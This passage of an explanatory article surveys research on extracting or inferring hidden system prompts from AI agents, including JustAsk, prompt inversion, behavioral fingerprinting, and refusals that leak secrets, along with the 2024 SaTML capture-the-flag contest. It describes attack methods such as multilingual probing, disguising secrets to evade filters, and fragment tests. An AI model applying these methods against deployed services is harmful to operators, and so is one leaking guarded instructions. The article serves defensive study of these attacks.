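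All 41 models passed, 85% of them on the first attempt. Models available only through their developers' servers took an average of 4.8 conversational turns, while models with public weights took 2.4. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, a plain request reached a similarity of 0.80 to the true text, and JustAsk reached 0.89 after ten attempts. Much of the result therefore did not depend on clever questioning.

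The 100% success rate depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 41 models, 37 would have passed at a threshold of 0.75, 30 at 0.80, and 19 at 0.85. The lowest model score was 0.715, just above the threshold that Zheng and colleagues chose after looking at how scores were distributed.

Some extractions could be checked against outside evidence. The text JustAsk got from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI published. It included a policy section with the same markup and specific details about xAI's products. This is good evidence that the extraction was accurate, although xAI's public repository had gaps, and Willison noted in July 2025 that the company was updating it by hand.

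Another comparison involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its software runs on the user's computer, and the company Piebald AI had decompiled it to recover its prompts. JustAsk's version of the prompt for the file-exploring sub-agent had a similarity of 0.94 to the decompiled text, and both contained the same strict ban on changing files. That prompt was only 439 tokens long, while the extracted prompts for the main agent and four sub-agents totaled 6,973 tokens.

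Zheng and colleagues also tested two coding tools whose prompts are public. The similarity to the true prompt was 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI but only 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

### Stable answers from a model with no prompt

These comparisons show that JustAsk can recover much of a real system prompt, but it is less clear that all 41 models had one. Zheng and colleagues accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' programming interfaces, or APIs. A developer who uses a model through an API normally supplies the system prompt, so if the developer leaves it out and nobody else adds hidden text, there is nothing to extract.

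When JustAsk questioned Claude Opus 4.5, the model shared some principles but denied having a verbatim document of instructions. That may well have been true, since Anthropic says that system prompt updates in its Claude apps do not apply to its API. JustAsk continued questioning the model, obtained a fuller description of its behavior, and recorded a success with a score of 0.874.

In a worked example in the paper, two strategies each get a model to state that a certain company made it, that it tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, and that it declines harmful requests. The two answers have a similarity of 0.891, which Zheng and colleagues treat as a successful extraction with high confidence. But companies train models to behave and describe themselves this way, so a model with no system prompt could easily write both answers. Zheng and colleagues classify 68% of the extractions as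 containing only a basic identity and generic guidelines of this kind. Only one model, Grok, gave verbatim text.

The extracted descriptions for 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as the developer. Those for StepFun's Step3 named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI, depending on the strategy, yet the model still passed with an average score of 0.770. Zheng and colleagues attribute such errors to training data that contained other companies' model outputs. Such data could also explain other parts of the extracted "prompts".

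Consistent answers are strong evidence of a hidden prompt only if models without one rarely give consistent answers. Suppose a model with a hidden prompt passes the consistency test 95% of the time, and a model without one passes 80% of the time. An observer who starts at even odds should raise the probability of a hidden prompt to only 54% after a pass. If models without a prompt passed just 5% of the time, a pass would raise it to 95%.

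The paper doesn't measure this second rate, because all its targets with a known answer had real prompts. Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and similarity to the true text, but only for targets that had a true text. In their test of defenses, they also built the "true" prompts partly from what they had extracted from the same models, so a model that ignored its prompt and described its training could still score well.

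The record of scores also has problems. The paper lists both kinds of agreement score for all 41 models, but according to a caption, the researchers recorded the same-strategy score for only two models and the other score for 32. The log for MiniMax M2.1 describes a single extraction and includes a note that further validation is unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement rather than accuracy when no true prompt is available. According to the lay summary of *Just Ask* on the conference's website, which omits this qualification, the system recovered the hidden instructions nearly every time.

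Some APIs, however, do add hidden text. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, August 2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API. The model gave the right date, which it could not have learned in training, so someone must have supplied it. Another user, Tommy Hughes, had extracted a longer text that included the date and a default level of detail of 3 on a 10-point scale. Willison could not confirm the full text, but GPT-5 also gave a value of about 3 when asked about this setting. A developer quotes a longer hidden message, with rules on formatting and tone, in the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*.

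A correct date is better evidence of a real leak than ten matching descriptions of a helpful assistant, because a model with no hidden text would be unlikely to produce the date by chance. A working password would be even better evidence. The Amap key in Yang and colleagues' study was similar, because the developer had to cancel it and a model has practically no chance of generating a working key by chance.

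Even when an agent consistently repeats a genuine text, the text may not come from its system prompt. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a long document about its values. Ten repetitions were identical except for one missing parenthetical, according to a passage that Willison quoted. Weiss thought the model had most likely memorized the text, but he could not rule out a "consistent hallucination". Anthropic's Amanda Askell later confirmed that the document was real, but the company had used it to train the model rather than putting it in the system prompt.

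Willison (2026) reported in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic released the full document that January. It has over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times as many as the published system prompt for the same model. A seven-of-ten rule would have accepted Weiss's extraction, correctly if the question was whether the text existed. But an outsider who mistook the extracted text for the kettle shop's system prompt would have learned nothing about the shop's refund policy.

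### Longer prompts and partial copies

An extraction can also come from a real prompt and still be a poor copy. This matters more for agents, whose prompts often include tool schemas and step-by-step procedures as well as a short description of a role. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, studied how extraction changes as prompts become more complex. Their paper uses 150 prompts at five levels:

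| Level | Approximate length in tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A role |
| 2 | 250 | A role, with either output formats or tools |
| 3 | 500 | A role, formats, tools and multi-step logic |
| 4 | 600 | The same, with defenses against extraction |
| 5 | Over 4,000 | Prompts from real services |

A simple existing attack did gradually worse from one level to the next. The levels differed in more than length, since the fourth added defenses. In another test, Li and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning and a record of its tool calls before its final answer. A separate program then removed everything but the final answer, as many commercial agents do. Extraction was also less accurate with this setup, especially in overall meaning.

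Common ways of scoring an extraction can hide such losses. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction that tells an agent to open a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarize them. One supposed extraction tells the agent to refuse to do all of these things. Another gives the right instruction in different words and in a structured format. Four widely used measures, each on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100, rate the opposite instruction far higher or somewhat higher than the correct one:

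| Extracted text | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite meaning, similar words | 59.1 | 84.0 | 93.8 | 96.7 |
| Same meaning, different words | 2.5 | 27.3 | 25.3 | 86.5 |

The first three measures depend mainly on shared words and word order, so adding "refuse to" to an instruction lowers the scores only slightly. BERTScore compares the meanings of individual words in context, but it still ranks the two texts in the wrong order. Someone trying to learn the kettle shop's rules would be worse off with a reversed instruction than with no extraction at all.

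Li and colleagues therefore added a measure of structural keywords. They use a language model to list the important terms in the true prompt, such as the agent's role, operations and restrictions, then calculate the percentage that appears in the extracted text. Their own extraction method, ExtraHerO, first works out a prompt's general structure, then fills in each part, using the gaps in earlier replies to decide what to ask next. It recovered an average of 31% of the structural keywords, compared with 20% for the best existing method, but results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

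The target in that test was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so the 31% figure is a poor guide to how much current models would disclose. The comparison between scoring methods is more useful because it depends less on the model.

In one example, ExtraHerO recovered all the structural keywords from a prompt for a warehouse's inventory assistant, including its three tools and the rule for when to reorder stock. It also invented instructions to consider supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. The keyword measure does not penalize such additions, so a recovered prompt can get a perfect score and still contain invented rules. An existing method got only a reply, in the prompt's output format, that the assistant needed a product number. That reply scored 83 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, though it revealed little beyond the format.

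Li and colleagues also tested six agents that operate phones, websites or desktop computers. ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of the structural keywords, while the existing methods mostly recovered none. The 4% was for SeeAct, a web agent with very long tool descriptions, yet that extraction still scored 78 out of 100 for similarity of meaning. A high similarity score therefore does not guarantee that an extraction contains the details an outsider would need, although Zheng and colleagues' scores may not be on the same scale.

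An incomplete copy of the prompt may still help an attacker. Li and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o abandon its task, and succeeded 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% of the time with the text from ExtraHerO. But they also worded the requests differently in the two cases. Attempts using text from a method that had recovered only 0.3% of the structural keywords still succeeded 41% of the time, so much of the increase may have come from the wording rather than the leaked prompt.

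## Reconstructing instructions from ordinary answers

The normal answers of the kettle shop's agent depend on its system prompt, even if the agent never quotes it. A customer who reads enough of them will notice that the agent stays polite, discusses only orders and products, and passes larger claims to staff. Prompt inversion makes this inference systematic. An observer collects ordinary answers and gives them to a model trained on many pairs of prompts and answers, which proposes instructions that would produce them.

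### Working backwards from answers

An early form of inversion needed token probabilities, which many services do not return. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced output2prompt, a method that needs only text. For training data, GPT-3.5 wrote about 25,000 system prompts based on the names and descriptions of real apps in OpenAI's GPT Store, then answered ordinary questions under each prompt. A small language model learned to predict the prompt from 64 short answers at a time. Given answers from an unfamiliar app, it writes a likely prompt.

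Blocking suspicious questions does not prevent this kind of reconstruction, which requires only ordinary answers. A guardrail against prompt extraction checks for requests for the hidden text, or for pieces of that text in the reply. Zhang and colleagues used only questions that a normal user might ask, and the app answered as intended. An observer can also work from answers that other people have published, without querying the service.

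For new prompts from the same GPT-3.5 collection, GPT-4o judged that 99% of the reconstructions would probably produce answers similar to those from the true prompts. But these test prompts closely resembled the training prompts. On 29 real prompts from the GPT Store, the figure fell to 65.5%, and the BLEU score for shared wording fell from 36.8 to 6.4 out of 100. Extra training on 50 real prompts did not help. GPT-4o made its judgments by reading each pair of prompts, and no one ran the prompts to compare the answers.

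The reconstructions were around 200 tokens long, regardless of the original prompt's length. They averaged 204 tokens for prompts averaging 433, so a reconstruction of an agent's prompt of several thousand tokens could only be a summary. Collecting more answers helped little in a test on users' prompts, where going from 64 answers to 256 raised the BLEU score from 56.8 to 57.7.

### Copying prompts that are for sale

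Online marketplaces sell prompts that produce a particular kind of result, such as product advertisements in a certain style. PromptBase, one of the largest, lists more than 130,000. Buyers normally see one example input and output before they pay, so anyone trying to reconstruct the prompt has one answer to work from rather than 64.

*PRSA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for reconstructing a hidden prompt from ordinary answers. It uses a language model to guess the prompts behind public examples in the same category as the target prompt, then compares the answers these guesses produce with the original answers. The comparison shows which features the model tends to miss in that category, such as tone or structure, and the method emphasizes them when it guesses the target prompt. It then removes words that probably came from the example's input, so that a prompt reconstructed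 from a mobile phone advertisement, for instance, should work for any product.

The researchers bought 360 prompts from PromptBase to check their results. They also tested 100 popular GPT Store apps described as having instructions against leaking their prompts.

| Target | Success rate of best earlier method | Success rate of PRSA |
|---|---|---|
| 180 marketplace prompts for GPT-3.5 | 8.3% | 31.7% |
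| 180 marketplace prompts for GPT-4 | 17.8% | 46.1% |
| 100 GPT Store apps | 39% | 52% |

A reconstructed prompt counted as a success if it produced answers similar enough to the original's in meaning, grammar and structure, even if the prompt's wording differed. For marketplace prompts, each success cost between 1.3% and 12.3% of the average purchase price, depending on the model.

On the GPT Store apps, PRSA succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 31% for a method that tries to make the app state its prompt, so the apps' protective instructions seem to have been less effective against inversion. However, PRSA can also ask an app to describe itself, so its success may not come entirely from observing the apps' normal work.

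One of these apps was Math, which has had more than a million conversations. While reconstructing its prompt, the researchers found a hidden joke feature that displays an ASCII-art story after a certain input in calculator mode. Math's developers confirmed the reconstructed prompt. However, inversion cannot be expected to uncover hidden triggers in general. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a history expert who becomes a technology forecaster when the user types a certain keyword. Someone who never types that keyword would only see evidence of the history expert.

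Yang and colleagues found that reconstructions tended to succeed when the answer revealed more about the prompt, measured as mutual information. If a prompt demands a catchy title, emoji and tags, for example, those features are visible in every answer. The method can fail on prompts for simple question answering, because the answers may show almost no trace of the instructions.

### Prompts written by real users

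Much of the earlier research on inversion used short, simple requests, such as a question about the three primary colors. *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the methods also work on prompts that real users had shared online. These prompts averaged 77 words, compared with 7 to 23 words in three academic collections.

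They generated one answer to each of 421 such prompts with GPT-3.5 and tried to recover the prompts from the answers. Existing methods, including PRSA, did poorly. The researchers then tried refining each guess by running it, having a language model describe how the resulting answer differed from the real one, and revising the guess accordingly. The table gives METEOR scores, which measure shared wording, on a scale from 0 to 1.

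| Method | Similarity to true prompt | Similarity to true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model to guess the prompt | 0.157 | 0.310 |
| PRSA, on prompts that fit a category | 0.207 | 0.323 |
| Refinement with GPT-3.5 | 0.253 | 0.440 |
| Refinement with GPT-4 Turbo | 0.260 | 0.586 |

With GPT-3.5, the refinement closed about 6% of the gap between PRSA's score and a perfect score for prompts, and 17% of the gap for answers. With GPT-4 Turbo, it closed about 7% of the gap for prompts and 39% for answers. The better model therefore reproduced the answers much more closely but recovered hardly any more of the prompts' wording.

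In one example, a user asked for a description of a new university course on any innovative topic, and the model chose the future of work. The refined guess at the prompt reproduced the answer well, but it presented the model's choice of topic as part of the user's request. Tan and colleagues consider this the fundamental difficulty, since an observer can't tell from the answer how general or specific the prompt was.

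Someone questioning a live agent has an advantage because they can repeat a request. Running the original request ten times would probably have produced courses on several topics, showing that the request didn't specify one. Tan and colleagues allowed only one answer per prompt, and their targets were complete requests rather than system prompts to which the observer adds a question. They also left out prompts with blanks for the user to fill in, which PRSA was partly designed to handle. Their results give good reason to distrust high scores on academic collections, but they don't show that inversion would do equally badly against the kettle shop.

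### When different instructions give the same answers

Recovering a prompt's wording and recovering its function are different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested output2prompt on 500 synthetic system prompts. It recovered none of them exactly, but a GPT model scored its results 79 out of 100.

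Newer methods recover exact wording more often, under favorable conditions. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict text backwards, from the end of an answer to the start of the prompt. It recovered 65% of 100 short user prompts exactly, compared with 25% for output2prompt. The target model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the rate dropped to 17% on answers from a model of another family. Output2prompt's reconstructions were still slightly closer in meaning, scoring 89 out of 100 against 86.

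Access to token probabilities also helps a great deal. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) reports a better way of using them, which raised exact recovery from 17% to 60% in one test. Ordinary text contains less information because it records only the token the model picked at each step. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) notes that different inputs produce different internal states in a model, so someone who could see those states could in principle work out the input. No existing method can do this reliably from the answers alone.

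Some uncertainty would remain even with a perfect method. Suppose an observer is deciding between two possible system prompts, p and q. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the answers are

P(p | answers) / P(q | answers) = [P(answers | p) / P(answers | q)] × [P(p) / P(q)]

If both prompts make the observed answers equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. Suppose p tells the kettle shop's agent to refund up to $225 without asking anyone, and q contains the same rule with an exception for December. The observer can't tell p from q through any number of conversations in March and has to ask in December. Repeating a question overcomes noise, as it did in the timing attacks on web servers, but it doesn't help here because any answer in March is as likely under p as under q.

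Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants. A competitor copying the shop's agent may accept either version, and a dishonest customer in March needs only the $225 figure. Someone after the staff override code needs every character. If the code doesn't affect the answers ordinary customers get, those answers leak none of its 35.7 bits, and inversion can only produce an invented code.

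### Checking whether two services share a prompt

Testing a guess is much easier than reconstructing a prompt from nothing. A 500-word prompt may hold thousands of bits of information, but deciding whether a service uses one particular prompt requires at most one bit. Levin and co-authors studied this problem, known as prompt membership inference, in 2025. *Don't Change My View* (2025) applies their method to audits for ideological bias and describes how it works. The tester asks the service and a model running the known prompt the same questions, several times each, then converts every answer into an embedding and measures the similarity between the two groups' average embeddings.

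Random variation alone will make the averages differ a little. To find out how much, the tester pools the answers to each question, splits them at random into two new groups, and repeats the split many times. If the real groups are less similar than nearly all of the random ones, the two services probably behave differently. The test is better at showing a difference than at showing that two prompts are the same, since different prompts may change only the answers to questions the tester didn't ask. A difference may come from the model or its settings rather than the prompt.

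Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, measured how well a prompt's owner could recognize a copy that someone has reworded. They collected 288,000 answers from four models on eight kinds of task. For each task they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase that served as the copy, and an unrelated prompt for a different task in the same field. With a, b and c as the average embeddings of the answers from the original, the suspected copy and the unrelated prompt, their score for each question is

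δ = cos(a, b) − cos(a, c)

Subtracting the second term corrects for the similarity between any two answers to the same question. The researchers report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a real copy gets a higher score than an unrelated prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.876 when both services ran on the same model and averaged 0.725 when they ran on different ones.

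The choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in answers on average. It explained 42.9% for school math problems, where prompts affect how the model sets out its reasoning, but only 1.7% for a test of general knowledge, where most questions have one standard answer. On a task with short, structured answers, adding one sentence asking for a formal tone reduced the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547.

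Chen and colleagues suggest treating a service as a copy if more than half of the questions give a positive score. About 79% of questions did so for real copies. At that rate, the majority-vote formula gives at least a 98% chance of catching a copy with 25 questions, if errors are independent. That figure doesn't cover false accusations. They expect an unrelated prompt to score around zero on average, so roughly half of its scores could be positive by chance, and a bare majority would be weak evidence of theft. The unrelated prompts also had different tasks from the original, and an honest competitor who wrote a prompt for the same task would be harder to tell apart from a thief.

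### Recognizing an agent from its conversations

An investigator often has no candidate prompt to test, only two conversations that may involve the same agent. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) built a "detective" agent that holds ordinary conversations with other agents. They collected 240,000 conversations with agents based on six models and 40 system prompts, covering 70 topics such as customer support and negotiation.

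A simple classifier that used word frequencies, punctuation and sentence length identified the underlying model 98% of the time, and distinguished two sizes of the same model 95% of the time. But it knew only six models, most of them small, and would have assigned any other model to one of those six. Telling two known system prompts apart worked 91% of the time on average, but less than 80% of the time when one was a paraphrase of the other.

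For unfamiliar prompts, the researchers trained a different model to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent. They tested it on five system prompts that were not in its training data, always comparing agents that ran on the same base model. The AUC was 0.77 with one pair of conversations, 0.83 with five conversations per agent and 0.94 with 50. Having another model reword every reply lowered the AUC by 0.10, but using ten pairs brought it back to 0.94. This suggests that the model's judgments depend more on what agents say than on their style.

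White and colleagues also tried the system on five airlines' customer-service assistants. After they removed the airlines' names, changed the flight details and dropped the first turn of each conversation, the AUC was 0.87 for single pairs and 0.93 with 50. The airlines may use different models, tools and policies, so the result shows that a deployed agent as a whole is recognizable, but not how much its system prompt contributes.

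A third test used conversations between suspected scammers and a simulated victim on social media and messaging services. The AUC for recognizing the same account was 0.96, but it fell to 0.81 when messages that scammers had reused word for word were removed.

This could help investigators connect scams that appear under different names, but treating a match as proof would be risky. At one setting with 50 conversations per agent, the system caught 76% of true matches and wrongly matched 7.3% of the other pairs. If an investigator compared 1,000 pairs of agents and ten were true matches, the system would find about eight of them, along with about 72 false matches. The investigator would need other evidence, such as payment records, to tell which were real.

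Customers could use the same technique to check whether a company has quietly changed the model or system prompt behind a service they pay for. They could compare conversations from different months without needing to know the old or new instructions. This is easier than tracking scammers, because customers can collect 50 conversations whenever they like.

Knowing which model is behind an agent can also help an attacker choose a way around its safety training, since some techniques work only on particular models. White and colleagues also warn that people with personalized agents may have distinctive system prompts, which could reveal who is behind an anonymous account. They want investigators to limit the technique to public commercial services and large malicious operations, and to stop if an agent starts revealing someone's private history, but a person trying to unmask an account would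 have no reason to follow those rules.

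## Refusals and filters that answer yes-or-no questions about hidden text

The kettle shop's override code has no effect on ordinary answers, so nobody can reconstruct it from them. It may still affect what the agent refuses to do. An agent told to protect the code may react differently to text that matches part of it than to text that doesn't, and anyone who can send messages can observe the difference.

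The factory's name is a simpler case. Suppose a customer asks about four kettle factories, and the agent replies that the shop has no connection with the first three and that it can't discuss the fourth. The agent has obeyed its instruction never to name the factory, but the customer now has a very good idea which one it is. If 32 factories are equally plausible, the name carries 5 bits of information, and the refusals can reveal all 5.

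Of the leaks from an agent, this one most closely resembles a padding oracle, because the reaction depends on both the secret and text the outsider chose. The evidence that real models behave this way is recent and small in scale.

### A secret given to 363 models

It comes from an appendix to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), which reports a much larger test of direct extraction. The project, called Nevan, tested 363 models from the catalog of OpenRouter, the forwarding service that the JustAsk researchers also used. Each model received a system prompt with a random 16-character code and an order not to reveal the code in any form or confirm or deny guesses about it. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, steered by a researcher, then tried to get the code. Nevan's software hid the code from this agent and recorded a success only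 when a reply contained it exactly.

The agent got the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Another 17 could not answer, for instance because they produced only audio. Excluding those, the rate was 86%. The agent failed to get the code from the remaining 50.

Confabulation might explain some of JustAsk's results but can't explain these. There are about 4.8 × 10²⁸ possible codes of this kind, so a model that outputs the correct one has copied it from its prompt.

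The 82% is the share of models that leaked at least once under sustained attack, not how often a model leaks. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues didn't repeat each attempt a fixed number of times, and they stopped targeting a model once it had leaked, which also makes it hard to compare methods. Of 300 successes (the 296 plus four on models released later), 170 involved a language other than English, most often French. But the researchers tried French first, when the easiest targets were still available, so its higher count doesn't show that it works better than other languages.

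Many of the 50 models that did not reveal their codes were among the newest from the largest companies, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models did not always do better, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 revealed their codes and the earlier GPT-5 did not. Toward the end, the researcher steered the agent through about 2,700 more conversations, most with the hardest targets, and got one more code. A model's success in keeping its code secret is still weak evidence of security, because an untried method might have worked.

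The code also had no stated purpose. A model might guard a code labeled as a bank password more carefully, but the test didn't measure that. The prompt also didn't give the model any other job, such as answering questions about kettles.

### Refusals that depended on the secret

One of the 50 was MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. After failing to get the code from it, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues checked whether its refusals revealed anything about the code. They compared its responses to harmless requests that contained a short fragment of the code, the same fragment with different capitalization, or no fragment. They then ran the same comparison on two other models, with 20 requests of each kind per model.

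| Model | Refusals without the fragment | Refusals with the fragment | Refusals with its capitalization changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

MiMo and DeepSeek showed the effect, and Gemini did not. The paper reports no statistical tests, but by a simple one, a split as uneven as MiMo's 8 to 0 would occur about once in 300 comparisons if the fragment made no difference, and one as uneven as DeepSeek's 10 to 0 about once in 2,300. The effect of capitalization is clear only for DeepSeek, since MiMo's 8 refusals against 3 could easily be due to chance.

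Nobody could attribute the refusals to the secret without the requests that left out the fragment. *AgentTell* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, makes the similar point that an action matching a secret in one session may only reflect a fixed preference, so evidence of a channel has to come from many sessions.

MiMo sometimes said it was refusing because the request overlapped with something it had to keep confidential. Its system prompt told it not to confirm or deny guesses, but this explanation confirms one. DeepSeek gave no reasons, and its refusals were just as informative, so telling a model to refuse without explanation would not have prevented the leak.

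A refusal can also disclose the secret directly. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) examined 895 adversarial trials in which a protected value was already in the model's input. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 trials, and in 27 of those the model quoted it while declining the request. The leaks were concentrated in a few of the nine configurations, and three never leaked. Measuring security by counting refusals would have counted those 27 replies as successful defenses.

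### How this compares with a padding check

Refusals from MiMo and DeepSeek work like the error messages in Vaudenay's attack on encrypted messages, except that a refusal signals a match, while an error meant that the guess was wrong. This reversal hardly matters to an outsider, who only needs a response that depends on the secret. A more important difference from the padding check is that nobody wrote a rule making MiMo refuse fragments of a code. The behavior presumably comes from how its developers trained it to handle confidential text, and an outsider has to test whether a given model has it.

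The refusals are also much noisier. A refusal is strong evidence of a match, but compliance is only weak evidence that the fragment is absent, since MiMo complied with 12 of the 20 requests that contained it. At that rate, the majority vote that overcame noise in the timing attacks would usually miss the match. Counting any refusal as a match works better. If MiMo's true refusal rate is 40% when the fragment is present, it would comply ten times in a row only 0.6% of the time.

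That calculation assumes that MiMo never refuses when the fragment is absent, and 20 requests are too few to establish this. Zero refusals in 20 requests is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 17%. Even at a rate of 1%, an outsider who tested 5,000 wrong fragments would get about 50 false matches. Gemini could also have a weak form of the effect that 20 requests missed.

MiMo and DeepSeek reacted to a fragment of the code, not just the whole code, so an outsider might be able to test guesses at the secret one piece at a time, as in the padding attack. The shorter the fragment that still causes refusals, the more useful this would be, because each extra character multiplies the number of possible fragments by 62. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested only one fragment of one code, so nobody knows whether the models would react to other parts of it or to other codes.

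The researchers also knew the code and chose the fragment from it, so the refusals did not reveal even one character they didn't already know. They say the behavior could make such an attack possible and leave a proper study to future work. Padding attacks, by contrast, have been run from start to finish on real systems.

Ordinary instructions would be harder to test this way than a random code. A harmless request has almost no other reason to contain part of a random code, so the comparison in the appendix was easy to interpret. But an agent may decline to discuss a phrase such as "refund limit" for reasons unrelated to its prompt. Still, an outsider often needs to distinguish only a few plausible rules, as with the 32 factories, and then doesn't need to test the secret in pieces.

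### The 2024 competition

Two years before Nevan, participants in a public competition noticed that defenses could confirm an attacker's guesses. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Some teams built defenses for a six-character secret in a system prompt, and teams then attacked one another's defenses. The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both long since replaced.

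A defense could have three parts: an addition to the system prompt, a short program that checked each reply and could change or block it, and a language model that did the same. Both filters could use the secret in their checks. The organizers accepted 44 of the 72 defenses submitted, after testing whether the protected models could still answer ordinary questions. Without that test, a defense that refused every request would have won.

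The attackers held 137,063 chats, about 4% of which led to a correct guess, and they broke every defense at least once. Filtering was unusually easy because the exact six-character secret was known in advance. Attackers still got past the filters by having the model express the secret in a form that the filter didn't recognize. GPT-3.5 was better than Llama 2 at following the instruction to keep the secret, but six of the seven best defenses used Llama 2. According to one of the winning teams, once GPT-3.5 complied with an attacker, it could also follow complicated instructions for disguising the secret. Llama 2 usually altered the secret only slightly, so a filter could catch it.

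In the practice phase, attackers could hold unlimited chats with defenses that contained random secrets. These secrets apparently did not change with every chat, since the organizers' notice to participants, SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Scoring rules, start time of the Evaluation phase, and other information* (2024), mentions plans to let teams reset a practice secret without first using up ten guesses.

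In the scored phase, each defense kept the same secret across all chats. A team could submit ten guesses per defense. A correct guess earned 1,050 points minus 50 for every chat the team had started with that defense, so the base score fell to zero at 21 chats. The penalty discouraged long series of questions, but attackers could still combine evidence from several chats. Debenedetti and colleagues mention that attackers extracted some secrets one character per chat, which couldn't have worked if the secret had changed each time.

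The limit of ten guesses applied only to guesses submitted for scoring. Some defenses responded differently when a reply contained the real secret, so teams could check a candidate without using up one of the ten. Filters that replaced characters of the secret also revealed which characters it contained.

All three winning defenses included decoys, which are false secrets placed in the prompt beside the real one. The decoys never changed, so attackers learned to recognize them, and a filter that reacted only to the real secret would have made them even easier to recognize. Two of the winning teams used filters that treated the decoys and the real secret alike, so a block on its own did not show whether the attacker had found the real secret or a decoy.

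Debenedetti and colleagues liken these leaks to an earlier result from some of the same researchers, in which the decisions of a filter that developers had added to a system also revealed information. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) studied filters that remove an example from a model's training data depending on which other examples are present. An outsider could use that dependence to determine, with high confidence, whether a particular example had been in the data.

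### Why a visible block is a signal

The problem is much older than language models. Statistical databases are supposed to answer questions about groups without revealing any individual's data, so a program may check each question and deny those whose answers would reveal too much. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example with three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest, and the program denies the request.

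Suppose a program stores three hidden numbers, and a user who knows they add up to 15 asks for the largest. The program denies a request only when the answer would reveal one of the numbers. If the largest were 7, the program would answer, because the user wouldn't know which of the three it was. If the largest is 5, all three must be 5, so the program denies the request. A user who knows this rule can work out all three numbers from the denial, so the program would have leaked no more by answering.

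A denial can also become informative when combined with a later answer. In another of the examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the program must not let anyone learn a number to within 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two and gets a denial, which means that both numbers are at most 1 or both are at least 99. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third, which seems safe to answer, and the program answers 50. The second number therefore can't be 99 or more, so the user learns that the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50, which reveals all three to within 1.

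Shmatikov explains that a denial leaks nothing if the program decides whether to answer without using the secret data, based only on the new question and the earlier questions and answers. The user already knows all of these, so they could have predicted the denial. This is called simulatable auditing.

The kettle shop could meet this condition by having the agent decline to discuss any factory, in the same words each time. A customer who suggests 32 names gets 32 identical refusals and learns only that the shop has this policy. But the agent would also turn away a customer who asks which company makes a replacement lid. A filter that looks for the real name blocks far fewer harmless conversations, so a customer learns more about the name from each block.

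The code presents the same choice. A filter that blocks only replies containing the code must compare each reply with it, so the customer can learn the result from whether a reply arrives. A filter whose blocks didn't depend on the code would have to block every reply containing a string of six letters and digits, even if the string is an order number.

A customer who sees a filter block only a few messages learns little about its general rules. But Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that an outsider can approximate a guardrail's decisions after observing many of them.

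An operator might instead hide the block by replacing the refusal with an ordinary-looking answer. PromptKeeper, for example, is a defense that generates a new reply from a dummy prompt. Replacing the refusal removes the most obvious signal, but the new answer may still depend on the secret in less obvious ways if the secret is in the model's input when it writes that answer.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested how well a trained program could infer a single-digit secret from a model's replies. Removing every digit from the replies hardly reduced its accuracy. For GPT-5.4, the most informative feature was the length of the reply, while for other models it was the meaning of the text or how often particular digits appeared. The program had seen all ten possible secrets in training, so the experiment provides little evidence about secrets that an observer has never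 encountered.

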